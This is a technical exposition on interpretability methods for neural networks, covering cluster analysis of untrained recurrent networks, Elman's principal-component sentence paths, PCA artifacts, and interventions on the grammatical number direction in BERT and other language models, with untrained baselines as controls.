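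The guarantee is weaker for large networks. The norm of a large random N × N matrix is about 2σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. If Elman's 150 hidden units started with weights between −0.3 and 0.3, the norm would be about 4.2, just over the limit. A typical difference between two states would still shrink by about half at each step, because the matrix stretches only a few directions by the full norm.

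Kolen repeated the demonstration on a sequential cascaded network, a design by Jordan Pollack in which each letter has its own recurrent matrix. The states again formed a hierarchy by recent input. He expected the same result from Michael Jordan's networks and from any other recurrent network that updates in discrete steps and has a finite set of inputs.

### What training can change

Contraction explains grouping by recent input, but some trained networks group their states in other ways. In the trained network with three hidden units that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues analyzed, grammar state 2 had a single cluster, although the grammar can enter that state by the letter P, T or X. Contraction doesn't explain this cluster, because it doesn't bring together strings that end in different letters.

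The activity levels printed for a similar network show that its hidden layer was not a contraction after training. The states after T and TX were 0.66 apart. Another X takes them to the states after TX and TXX, which were 0.69 apart. If L were below 1, the distance would have shrunk. The recurrent matrix must have had a norm of at least 4 × 0.69 / 0.66, or about 4.2. If the weights had started between −0.5 and 0.5, the initial norm of the 3 × 3 matrix could not have been more than 1.5.

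Training had therefore changed both how the hidden layer moved from state to state and how the output units responded to it. Kolen's account fits the network with 15 hidden units better, because that network's cluster tree divided most of the grammar states by letter.

The Reber grammar is a favourable case for Kolen's argument because the last two letters are enough to determine the state. Suppose a network instead has to track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. If the earlier part of the string can be anything, the answer can't be determined from the last few symbols. An untrained network that groups strings by their endings would therefore mix even and odd strings in every cluster. If a trained network's clusters separated them, contraction could not have produced the separation.

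Contraction doesn't explain Elman's word categories either, because it groups states by recent words rather than by category. If an untrained version of his tree showed any category structure, it would have to come from the averaging that Plate warned about.

### The untrained network as a baseline

Tiňo and colleagues agreed with Kolen that the clusters appear before training, but disagreed that they are uninformative. They credited the name "architectural bias" to Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who in 1999 had found useful structure in the hidden layers of untrained SRNs but had not explained where it came from.

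Strings that end in the same way often continue in the same way, so a cluster of strings with similar endings can be useful for prediction. A Markov model relies on the same regularity when it predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols (the context), using counts from the training data. The number of possible contexts grows quickly with the length of the memory. With four symbols and a memory of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 contexts, many too rare to give reliable counts. A variable memory length Markov model avoids this by adding an earlier symbol to a context only if doing so changes the prediction noticeably.

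Tiňo and colleagues showed that an untrained network with small weights does something similar. When many histories share a long ending, their states form a dense region, and a clustering method that places more clusters in dense regions separates those histories by longer endings. The Markov model's contexts depend on what comes next, while the network's clusters depend only on how often each history occurs.

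To test how well such clusters predict, they built what they called neural prediction machines:

1. Run the training sequence through a network with fixed weights and record every hidden state.
2. Divide the states into as many as 300 clusters with k-means, which looks for a chosen number of centres and assigns each state to the nearest.
3. Count the symbols that follow the states in each cluster.
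4. On new data, find the centre nearest to the current state and predict from its counts.

The networks had 16 hidden units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The score was the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

One sequence recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, with each change coded as one of four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which 1 and 3 pair like one kind of bracket and 2 and 4 like another. The first symbol of a long string determines the last, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

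| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Trained networks, using their own outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Best possible | not known | 0.477 |

On the laser data, the untrained networks did slightly better than the Markov model, and training improved the score by only 0.03. Anyone who looked only at the trained networks would have greatly overestimated the effect of training. On the nested strings, however, training closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the untrained networks' score and the best possible score.

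Only the hidden layer is untrained here, since counting the symbols that follow each cluster is also a way of learning from data. The laser result therefore supports Kolen's view that learning how to read fixed states can achieve a lot, though the results on nested strings show the limits of this approach. Tiňo and colleagues recommended always comparing a trained network with both a Markov model and clusters from the same network before training. This comparison measures how much training contributed, which is hard to judge by comparing two cluster trees.

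### Echo state networks

Researchers have also built working networks on random hidden layers. In an echo state network, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001, the input and recurrent weights keep their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, usually by linear regression. Any structure in the hidden layer must therefore come from the network's design, the random weights and the input sequence.

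In *Learning grammatical structure with Echo State Networks*, Tong, Bickett and colleagues (2007) tested these networks on next-word prediction with a simple grammar that Elman had used. They found that the networks could perform comparably to an SRN without having their internal representations trained. Accurate prediction on such a grammar is therefore weak evidence that a network's hidden layer has learned grammatical categories.

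Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, noted that several other studies had found relatively poor generalization to new kinds of sentences. They examined why, using an artificial language with 12 nouns, 10 verbs and relative clauses. In the 5,000 training sentences, nouns for males were never subjects and nouns for females were never objects. The 2,700 test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys chase girls that men see".

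Frank and Jacobsson compared two networks of the same design, both with random recurrent weights. One also had random input weights, while the other's input weights were first adjusted to the training sentences by a quick procedure that didn't use prediction errors. They then extracted a finite-state machine from each network, using an algorithm that splits and merges regions of the state space until each state and input lead to a single next state. The network with adjusted input weights generalized much better and gave a concise machine that a person could understand. The network with random input weights had a highly fragmented state space and gave a huge machine.

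Random input weights probably cause the fragmentation. They make "boys" no more similar to "girls" than to "chase", so a noun in an unfamiliar position can put the network in a state unlike any that the output weights were trained on. If words with similar uses have similar input weights, the new state is close to one from training.

Echo state networks can also have trouble with long-range dependencies. Tepper reported that an echo state network could not fully learn a grammar in which related symbols were separated by varying delays. We would expect this from contraction, because the trace of an early symbol fades with every later one.

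### Testing the clustering hypothesis

Many methods for analyzing recurrent networks assume that states with the same role in a task form clusters. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, called this the clustering hypothesis and tested it on 1,950 trained networks. These included Elman networks and two later designs, the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates control what the network retains.

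The networks learned to recognize strings from 59 regular languages and 15 context-free ones. A finite-state grammar can describe any regular language. Context-free languages include nested structures such as matched brackets, which require a stack (a memory that returns the most recent item first). Muškardin and colleagues analysed networks with at least 80% accuracy. They ran test strings through each network and the correct automaton side by side, and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's state at that moment.

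They measured the ambiguity of each cluster as

−Σ p(q) log p(q)

where p(q) is the proportion of the cluster's members that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. The result is 0 if all the members belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them. A clustering was perfect if every cluster had an ambiguity of 0. For comparison, they also trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, that had access to the correct labels.

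| Method | Perfect results, regular languages (1,350 networks) | Perfect results, context-free languages (600 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, one cluster per automaton state | 49 | 0 |
| k-means, eight clusters per automaton state | 783 | 10 |
| Logistic regression with the correct labels | 1,235 | 43 |

The context-free figures do not account for the contents of the stack. Including the stack's height or top symbol raised the k-means result only to 16 out of 600.

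For regular languages, the clusters usually kept the automaton's states separate but split them into smaller groups. Only 4% of the networks gave a perfect match with one cluster per state, compared with 58% with eight clusters per state. An earlier version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), suggests a reason. A network built by hand to imitate an automaton forms a separate cluster for each combination of state and letter.

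Adding clusters makes a perfect score easier to get, because smaller clusters are less likely to have mixed members. Another method, mean shift, gave perfect results for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes found as many as 1,500 clusters among roughly 2,500 states. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledged that such clusters hardly group anything.

The main comparison didn't include untrained networks, so it is unclear how many of the 783 perfect results would have appeared without learning. Many could have in languages where a few recent letters determine the state. The study offers some indirect evidence that training mattered. For regular languages, ambiguity was lower in more accurate networks, with a correlation of −0.80. If the clusters had come entirely from the architecture, accuracy should have made little difference. But harder languages could have caused both lower accuracy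 and more ambiguous clusters, so running the same networks before training would be a better test.

For context-free languages, the correlation was −0.01, and even accurate networks did not form clusters that matched the automaton. Muškardin and colleagues concluded that clustering alone is not a reliable way to analyze recurrent networks on such languages, and they expected natural language to be even harder.

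### Feedforward networks and random transformers

Kolen limited his criticism to recurrent networks and accepted that cluster analysis might be justified for feedforward ones. NETtalk, for example, has no feedback, so differences between earlier letters can't shrink step by step. But a random feedforward network tends to give similar hidden patterns for similar inputs, so cluster analysis of a trained feedforward network also needs an untrained control.

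Recent work on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, shows how much this control can matter. Researchers often analyze transformers with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns many directions in the activation space and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. A language model then describes each direction from the texts that activate it most. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts which other texts, or which words in them, activate the direction.

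Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. As a further control, they fed trained models random noise in place of each word's code, choosing new noise every time the word appeared.

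In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. With random weights, most directions responded to one or a few tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input). In the trained models, the directions responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features.

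The untrained transformers resembled Kolen's untrained SRN in that the structure present without learning mostly identified the current input. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure. That seems right, because a direction that responds to a single word is easy to describe and scores well whether or not it reflects any learned computation. Heap and colleagues claimed only that average scores fail to show the difference between trained and random models, not that trained models contain nothing more than random ones.

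Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted learning in the autoencoder instead, to test whether the analysis alone could produce the good scores. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

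A cosine of 0.8 still allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a useful feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, reconstruction fell much further, to 58% of the variance explained in one design, compared with 85% after full training. The descriptions and several other tests still scored well enough that they concluded the standard measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

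Some measures do separate trained from random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for individual dimensions with a clear meaning in three language models and repeated the search with random weights. None of 175 candidate features passed the threshold in two of the random models, and 11 passed in the third. The random models' average scores, 0.60 to 0.68, were still above chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between word codes that survive random weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared one small model with a random copy and found that, by one measure, an autoencoder's directions were spread more unevenly through the space for the trained model in all ten layers.

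*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests checking whether autoencoders with different random starting values find the same features. In a random GPT-2 model, the features scored well but did not reappear from one autoencoder to the next. This check would not have helped with Kolen's network, because untrained recurrent networks with different small weights all tend to group their states by recent input. Their clusters can therefore be highly reproducible without learning.

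## Elman's principal-component paths through sentences

Elman's 1990 tree dealt only with categories such as noun and verb, which a word keeps wherever it occurs. In his 1991 paper, he asked whether a recurrent network could also represent roles such as subject and object, and the clauses they belong to. "Window", for example, is the object of "the boy broke the window" and the subject of "the window broke", though it is a noun in both. Elman was partly answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that a pattern of active units can show which concepts a system has in mind, but not how those concepts fit together.

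A cluster tree loses the order of the network's states, which Elman thought was part of what the network had learned. A state may matter because of which states can follow it, and a grammatical sentence would then be one that takes the network through a permitted series of states. Elman therefore plotted the network's path through a sentence, one word at a time.

### A grammar with relative clauses

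The sentences in the 1990 simulation had two or three words and a single clause. For the new one, Elman wrote a grammar that could put clauses inside other clauses:

| Feature | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A verb agrees with its subject | John feeds dogs |
| Object required | "chase" and "feed" | girls feed dogs |
| Object optional | "see" and "hear" | girls see; girls see boys |
| No object | "walk" and "live" | girls live |
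| Relative clause | Any common noun can have one | dog who boys feed sees girl |

Relative clauses complicate the other rules. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the main verb, "sees", agrees with "dog", although "boys" is closer. "Feed" needs an object, but no noun follows it because "dog" is already its object. A relative clause can also contain another, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

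Elman gave the vocabulary as 23 items, though the grammar he printed has 24: eight common nouns, two names, twelve verb forms, "who" and the full stop. Each item had a one-hot code. The simple recurrent network had 70 hidden units between two layers of ten units, and the drawing in Elman's manuscript shows 26 input units and 26 output units.

In pilot runs, the network failed to learn when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through a new set of 10,000 sentences:

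| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length, including the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.0 |

He then froze the weights and tested the network on a new set of sentences like those of the fourth phase. As in 1990, he compared its outputs with the true likelihoods of each next word. The mean cosine between them was 0.852 (standard deviation 0.259). The error was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for the best network that activated all its output units equally. Cartling later re-examined how well a simple recurrent network learns a context-free grammar and got significantly better performance than Elman, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography.

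The test sentences were not all unfamiliar. The grammar allows only 440 different sentences without a relative clause, and the first training phase alone would have contained most of them. Any evidence of generalization therefore has to come from the longer sentences. Elman showed the network's predictions throughout one of these, "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "boys who Mary", it predicted a verb that needs an object. After "chases", it predicted another verb instead of a noun, and one that agreed with "boys". (Elman's text describes this verb as singular, evidently a slip, since the sentence needs a plural.)

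These predictions show that the hidden state after "boys who Mary chases" must differ from the state after "boy who Mary chases", because the output units get all their information from the hidden layer. The paths could also show where in the state space that difference lies, and whether the network represents number the same way in every sentence.

### From hidden states to a path

Elman passed the training set through the finished network, saved all the hidden vectors and calculated their principal components. He then ran a few chosen sentences through the network. The position of the hidden state h(t) on component k is

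zₖ(t) = vₖ · (h(t) − m)

where vₖ is the component's direction, with length 1, and m is the mean hidden vector. Suppose a network has two hidden units, both with a mean of 0.5, and its first component is the direction in which they rise together, (0.71, 0.71). If a three-word sentence produces the states (0.9, 0.7), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.3), its positions are 0.42, 0.14 and −0.35. Plotting these in order gives the sentence's path on that component. Elman drew some of his paths this way, with time along the horizontal axis. In others he plotted one component against another and joined the points in the order of the words.

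To study number agreement, he used four sentences:

- boys hear boys
- boy hears boys
- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

Component 2 seemed to mark the number of the main subject. In the two short sentences, the paths separated slightly at the first word and came together once the network had processed the main verb. In the longer ones, they stayed apart throughout "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb. This timing fits the task, because the subject's number doesn't affect anything after that verb.

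To compare verb classes, Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" on components 1 and 3. The three verbs lay at different points. "Boy" was in the upper right as a subject and lower down as an object. He reported that component 4, which he didn't plot, separated nouns from verbs regardless of their role.

His last plots, which used components 1 and 11, are the most relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The path for "boy chases boy" started at the lower left, went up and further left for the verb, then crossed to the upper middle for the object. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause followed a similar path, shifted left and slightly down. A relative clause stayed closer to the noun it modified, whether that was the subject or the object. A second relative clause inside the first was shifted again. Elman wrote that all sentences with the same grammatical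 form followed the same pattern.

Elman concluded that the network represented both grammatical relations and the way clauses fit inside one another. The network marked the depth of a clause by a shift in its state, whereas a conventional parser would keep unfinished clauses on a stack. The representation degraded after about three levels of embedding. This does the most harm when one clause interrupts another, because the network still has to produce a verb that agrees with the earlier subject.

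Elman also argued more broadly that words resemble the numbers of a combination lock more than building blocks that a listener retrieves and assembles. Each number moves the lock from its present state to a new one, and the final state reflects the whole sequence without containing the numbers themselves.

### Patterns that come from repeated words

Some of what the plots show would appear in almost any recurrent network. Without the S-shaped function, the thresholds and the extra layers, the hidden state is a sum of the effects of the current word and all the earlier ones:

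h(t) = a(wₜ) + U a(wₜ₋₁) + U² a(wₜ₋₂) + …

Every noun in the embedded-clause sentences was "boy" and every verb was "chases". Whenever "boy" follows "chases", the first two terms are the same, so the path returns to roughly the same place. A relative clause begins with "who", which affects later points on the path differently from "boy" and so shifts the positions of the words that follow. An untrained network could therefore also repeat the shape of a clause in a slightly different position.

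The subject and object regions have a similar problem. A subject at the start of a sentence follows a full stop, and the objects in these sentences follow a verb, so the preceding word alone would separate them. The plot also provides less evidence than it appears to. All three sentences begin with "boy", so if the network started each from the same state, the three subject points are the same point drawn three times. Comparing "boy" at the start of a sentence with "boy" as the subject of a relative clause, after "who", would have tested whether the region corresponded to subjects.

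Three verbs with different codes will occupy different points even if the network has not learned their classes. Elman's grammar had two verbs in each class, so he could have checked whether "walks" was near "lives", "sees" near "hears" and "chases" near "feeds".

The number result is harder to explain without training. The two long sentences share every word from "who" until the main verb, and in an untrained network with small weights, shared words make states converge. If the recurrent weights had started between −0.3 and 0.3, as in NETtalk, each shared word would have reduced a typical difference between the states to about 36% of its size, leaving only about 5% after "who boys chase". A separation that lasted until the main verb therefore suggests that training had taught the network to remember the first noun.

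The same reasoning supports Elman's result for doubly embedded clauses. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the verb of each relative clause ends the same four-word sequence, "chases boy who chases". An untrained network would have reduced the earlier difference to less than 2%, but Elman's network still placed the two clauses visibly apart. He found this curious, because the prediction task did not require the network to distinguish them at that point. He compared it with the extra distinctions that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found in their networks.

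These percentages are estimates for a typical random network. A direct comparison would have run Elman's sentences through his network's starting weights, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Seventy components to choose from

Elman identified component 2 by examining paths "along various dimensions". He didn't report how many he examined or what he would have counted as a failure. A network with 70 hidden units has 70 components, which can be plotted in 2,415 pairs. Some of these plots will show an apparently meaningful pattern by chance.

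If a component is unrelated to grammatical number, and the positions of the four agreement sentences on it are independent draws from the same distribution, the 24 possible orders of the sentences are equally likely. Eight of them put both singular sentences on one side of both plural ones, so the chance of a perfect separation is 1/3. If all 70 components were like this, about 23 would be expected to separate the sentences perfectly. If they were also independent of each other, the count would usually be between 15 and 31.

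The real sentences were not independent in this way. Two began with "boy" and two with "boys", so the first word probably gave only two distinct points, which nearly any component would separate. Only the two long sentences tested memory. One of their paths has to stay above the other at all four words before the main verb. If a coin toss decided the order at each word, this would happen on one component in eight, or about nine of the 70. The real figure could be higher, because each state depends on the last and so the order is likely to persist.

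Neither calculation includes the size of the separation or the way the paths converge at the main verb, both of which make the result more convincing than an ordering alone. Component 2 is also an obvious place to look, since Elman advised starting with the components that had the largest eigenvalues. He didn't explain why he preferred the less obvious component 11 to components 2 to 10.

The eleventh component's share of the variance must have been small. Elman plotted the 70 eigenvalues on a scale from 0 to 1.5 but gave no percentages. The eleventh largest can account for at most one eleventh of the total, or 9%, and only if the first eleven are equal and the rest are zero. The component may still matter, because variance is a poor guide to what the output units use. But in a plot of the sentence paths, stretching each axis to fill the page can make a small shift on component 11 look as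 important as a much larger one on component 1.

Elman could easily have addressed this problem by choosing the component with one set of sentences and testing it on another. After finding component 2 with "boy" and "boys", he could have tried "girl" and "girls", "cat" and "cats", and "dog" and "dogs". If the component had nothing to do with number, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of putting all three pairs in the same order as the first. This would also have tested whether the component represented number in general or only the difference between two particular words, which his four sentences can't show.

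PCA is linear, which Elman acknowledged as a shortcoming. If grammatical number depended on whether two components had the same sign, neither component would separate singular from plural by itself.

### Smooth curves without a cause

PCA can also produce regular curves from data with no meaningful pattern. Other researchers had been using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) wanted to know what such a plot would look like for a process with no goal. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, they studied a point that takes random steps through a high-dimensional space.

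They proved that, for a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

This is 61% for component 1 and 15% for component 2. After t of n steps, the walk's position on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

The walk traces half a cosine wave on component 1 and a full cosine wave on component 2. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the theory closely.

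Smooth signals can cause similar problems. In "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that change smoothly, or that have the same shape but start at different times, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss his paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of different starting times. If a neuron's response z(t) occurs slightly early, by τ, it is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). Small timing differences between neurons therefore add the slope, z′(t), as a separate pattern, which PCA can extract as its own component.

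These effects are unlikely to explain the shape of Elman's paths. The random-walk result requires more dimensions than steps, but he had 70 dimensions and about 60,000 steps, one per word, if he used the final training set. He calculated the components from the whole set, not from the few sentences he plotted. A wave that spanned the whole set would be almost flat over a sentence of four to ten words, so it couldn't produce the turns in his plots.

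Each new word moves the network's state a long way, and the influence of earlier words usually fades, so the states also don't drift like a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein considered walks that a force pulls back toward the centre. As the pull grows stronger, the variance spreads more evenly over the principal components, until at full strength each point is independent of the last.

The danger would have been greater if Elman had calculated new components from each sentence. His longest example has ten states, including the full stop, so there would have been far more dimensions than points. The same danger applies to plots of a network's development over training, where the changes are gradual. Even there, the turning points of a smooth curve can still line up with real changes when a process develops in stages, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *the purposeful drunkard*.

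### Changing the number and watching the verb

A component that reliably separates singular from plural might still have no influence on the predicted verb. Elman's 70 hidden units fed a layer of ten units, so at least 60 independent directions in the hidden layer had no effect on the current prediction. They could, however, affect later predictions through the context units. Component 2 could lie partly or even mostly in those directions.

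Elman didn't change component 2 to test whether the network uses it for agreement. An experimenter could stop the network after "boy who boys chase", move its state along component 2 to the value it has after "boys who boys chase", and leave everything else alone. If the network uses this component for agreement, its prediction should change from singular verbs to plural ones, without changing which types of verb it predicts.

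In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) ran such a test on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They hid the main verb in sentences like "the author that the teachers admire is happy" and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to "is" or "are". Each of BERT's 12 layers represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers.

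They didn't look for number among the principal components. Instead, they trained a linear classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones, using 4,000 labelled hidden vectors. The classifier's weights gave the first direction. They removed that direction from the vectors, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated the procedure to get up to eight directions at right angles to each other. They then changed each hidden vector h to

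h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ

where bⱼ is one of the directions and λⱼ is the vector's position along it. Setting α to 1 erases those positions, and setting it to 2 reverses them. The clearest results came from eight directions and an α of 5:

| Where they changed the vectors | Correct verbs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.7% |
| Layer 8, every word | 15.4% |
| Layer 8, subject only | 57.5% |
| Layer 12, hidden verb only, using directions found at the verb | 7.6% |

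After the change, BERT usually chose the wrong verb, as expected if the directions control agreement. If the change had only destroyed the information about number, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Hao and Linzen found the directions with one set of sentences and measured the effect on another, which avoids the selection problem in Elman's study. They got similar results from 25 other versions of BERT started from different random weights.

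They also checked that they hadn't simply disrupted the model. Changing words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions had no effect on how well BERT predicted those words. Doing the same along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53-fold. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, keeping the same sentences but replacing the two verb forms with arbitrary words, which an intervention specific to agreement should not affect.

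One weakness is that an α of 5 moves a position from λ to −4λ, which may be well beyond any value in an ordinary sentence. Hao and Linzen reported that smaller changes had weaker effects but led to the same conclusions. Their sentences also followed a uniform template, and they acknowledged that other factors might influence the verb in more natural text.

Where BERT stored the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" gives the subject's number, and changing that word alone in any layer from 0 to 6 was enough to switch the verb between singular and plural. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", the singular "admires" also shows the subject's number. Changing "author" there had no effect, even together with "admires", because BERT had spread the information to other words.

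Elman's network could not store number at several positions like this, because it had one hidden state and had to preserve the subject's number through every intervening word. In a transformer, a component called an attention head can copy the number directly from an earlier word. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) identifies one head in Google's Gemma that writes the subject's number along a single direction, and uses PCA on the head's outputs as part of the evidence. A unit later in the model favours plural verbs when its activity is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) likewise attributes the transfer of number to a single head in Pythia-1b.

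Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, extended the intervention to six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. His method looks for directions along which the hidden states vary and which also affect the choice of verb. It starts with a table whose entry for inputs a and b is

hₐ · ∇f(h_b)

where hₐ is the hidden vector for input a, measured from the mean. The score f is higher when the model prefers "are" and "were" to "is" and "was", and ∇f(h_b) gives the direction that would raise this score fastest for input b. PCA uses only the hidden vectors.

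In each model, the method found one dominant direction for grammatical number in the later layers. Schiffman measured agreement by the chance that a plural sentence gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. Keeping only this direction left the measure at 0.91 or more in every model, and reversing it brought the measure down to 0.10 or less. After "the key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When he applied the reversal throughout longer passages, one model wrote "all men is created equal".

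Removing the direction gave 0.25 or less. This is a strong effect, but a clean erasure would have given 0.5, so something left in the hidden state must have favoured the wrong verb. Schiffman also tested the direction found by PCA and reported that it did not both preserve agreement when it was all that remained and destroy agreement when he removed it. PCA therefore can't be relied on to find the direction that controls the verb, even in models where a single direction has most of the control.

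Interventions can also be misleading. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions related to number in Pythia-70M. Removing the plural directions from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had a weaker, opposite effect. The singular directions were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov inferred that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, so reversing a direction may not always be the right way to change a subject's number.

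Forcing one of their directions to a high value after phrases like "the man that the dog bites" consistently made plural verbs more likely. Without this intervention, though, the direction's value followed the grammatical number of "dog" rather than "man", so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree, even though it could change that verb. Elman's "boy who boys chase" has the same structure. His paths show the values that component 2 normally takes in such a sentence, which an intervention alone would not reveal, but they don't show whether changing those values would change the verb.

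## Several analysis methods compared on one reading network

Elman used cluster analysis on one network and PCA on another, so his results don't allow a direct comparison of the two methods. Bullinaria applied both, and several others, to a single hidden layer. His network pronounced all its training words correctly, so he could use its pronunciations to check each method. If a method grouped a word with others that the network pronounced differently, it had failed to show something the network had learned.

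### A hidden layer with units to spare

Like NETtalk, the network read text through a window and gave the pronunciation of the middle letter. The window held 13 letters, and the network used one-hot codes for letters and for the 38 phonemes. It had two sets of output units because a letter sometimes stands for two sounds, as "x" does in "box". Usually one set gave a sound and the other a blank, and for a silent letter both gave blanks.

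Bullinaria let the training procedure align letters with sounds instead of doing it by hand. For each word, the procedure compared the network's output with all the possible alignments and used the one with the smallest error. Sensible alignments recur in many words, so the procedure gradually came to choose them. This removes one doubt about NETtalk, whose alignments may have reflected somebody's judgement about which letters go with vowel sounds.

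The training set had 2,998 one-syllable words, which gave 12,744 windows. The network learned every word, including irregular ones such as "give" and "pint", and scored 98.8% on 166 made-up words.

Bullinaria used 300 hidden units, although about 30 would have been enough for the training words. He wanted to model reading problems after brain damage, which required a network that could lose any single unit or connection with little effect. The extra units made the hidden layer much harder to analyze.

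### Words in the wrong cluster

Bullinaria first averaged the hidden activity for each of the 65 main pairings of a letter with a sound, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done, and clustered the averages. The resulting tree had separate groups for vowels, consonants and silent letters, with a few exceptions, such as "k" pronounced /k/ among the silent letters. Some vowels grouped by letter and others by sound. The "a" pronounced /o/ joined the other "a" pairings, while "i" and "y" grouped by whether the sound was long or short. Because both patterns appeared in the same tree, a difference in output code or clustering method can't explain why some vowels grouped by letter and others by sound.

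The problems appeared when he clustered individual words. He took 72 occurrences of the vowel "i", which is long in "hive" and short in "hit". The tree seemed to separate the two sounds clearly, but it put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". It also put words like "bind" and "rind" in the wrong group. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, even though the network pronounced those correctly.

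Overlap in spelling may explain part of this grouping. "Give" and "gibe" differ in one letter, as do "pint" and "tint", so the words in each pair share most of their active input units. Even a network with random weights would tend to give them similar hidden patterns. Bullinaria didn't include an untrained control, so we can't tell how much of the grouping came from the input and how much from learning the rule.

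A third tree combined 68 occurrences of "a" and "o" with the averages for their eight pronunciations. The "a" words clustered reasonably well around their averages. The "o" words were scattered, and their averages were closer to each other than to the words they represented.

This can easily happen when points are widely scattered. Suppose 25 activation vectors lie at a distance r from the centre of the state space, in unrelated directions. Their average is only r/√25, or 0.2r, from the centre. The averages of two such groups are about 0.28r apart, while a typical vector is 0.98r from its own group's average. A tree of averages could show these two averages as close neighbours even though the original vectors form no groups.

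Within each of the three trees, the distances between points were also nearly equal. The mean distance was 3.8 for the "i" words, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 4.4 for the "a" and "o" words, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The forks therefore depended on fairly small differences in distance. Reducing the hidden layer to 30 units didn't fix the misplaced exceptions.

### Two-dimensional maps

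The first two principal components of the 65 averages also separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. For individual words, however, "give" and the "-ind" family were again in the wrong places. In the full training data, the first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, or 24% in total, so a three-dimensional plot would leave out about three quarters of it. Even with 30 hidden units, they accounted for only 38%.

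Bullinaria next tried multidimensional scaling, which maps points onto a page so that those far apart in state space stay far apart. It starts from a rough arrangement, such as the first two principal components, and moves the points in small steps until the order of the distances between them, from smallest to largest, matches the original order as closely as possible. The procedure can stop at an arrangement that small steps can't improve, even though a different start would lead to a better one, so it is best to try several starting arrangements.

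For the 65 averages, the rank correlations between the mapped and original distances were:

| Map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Scaling, one dimension | 0.50 |
| First two principal components | 0.56 |
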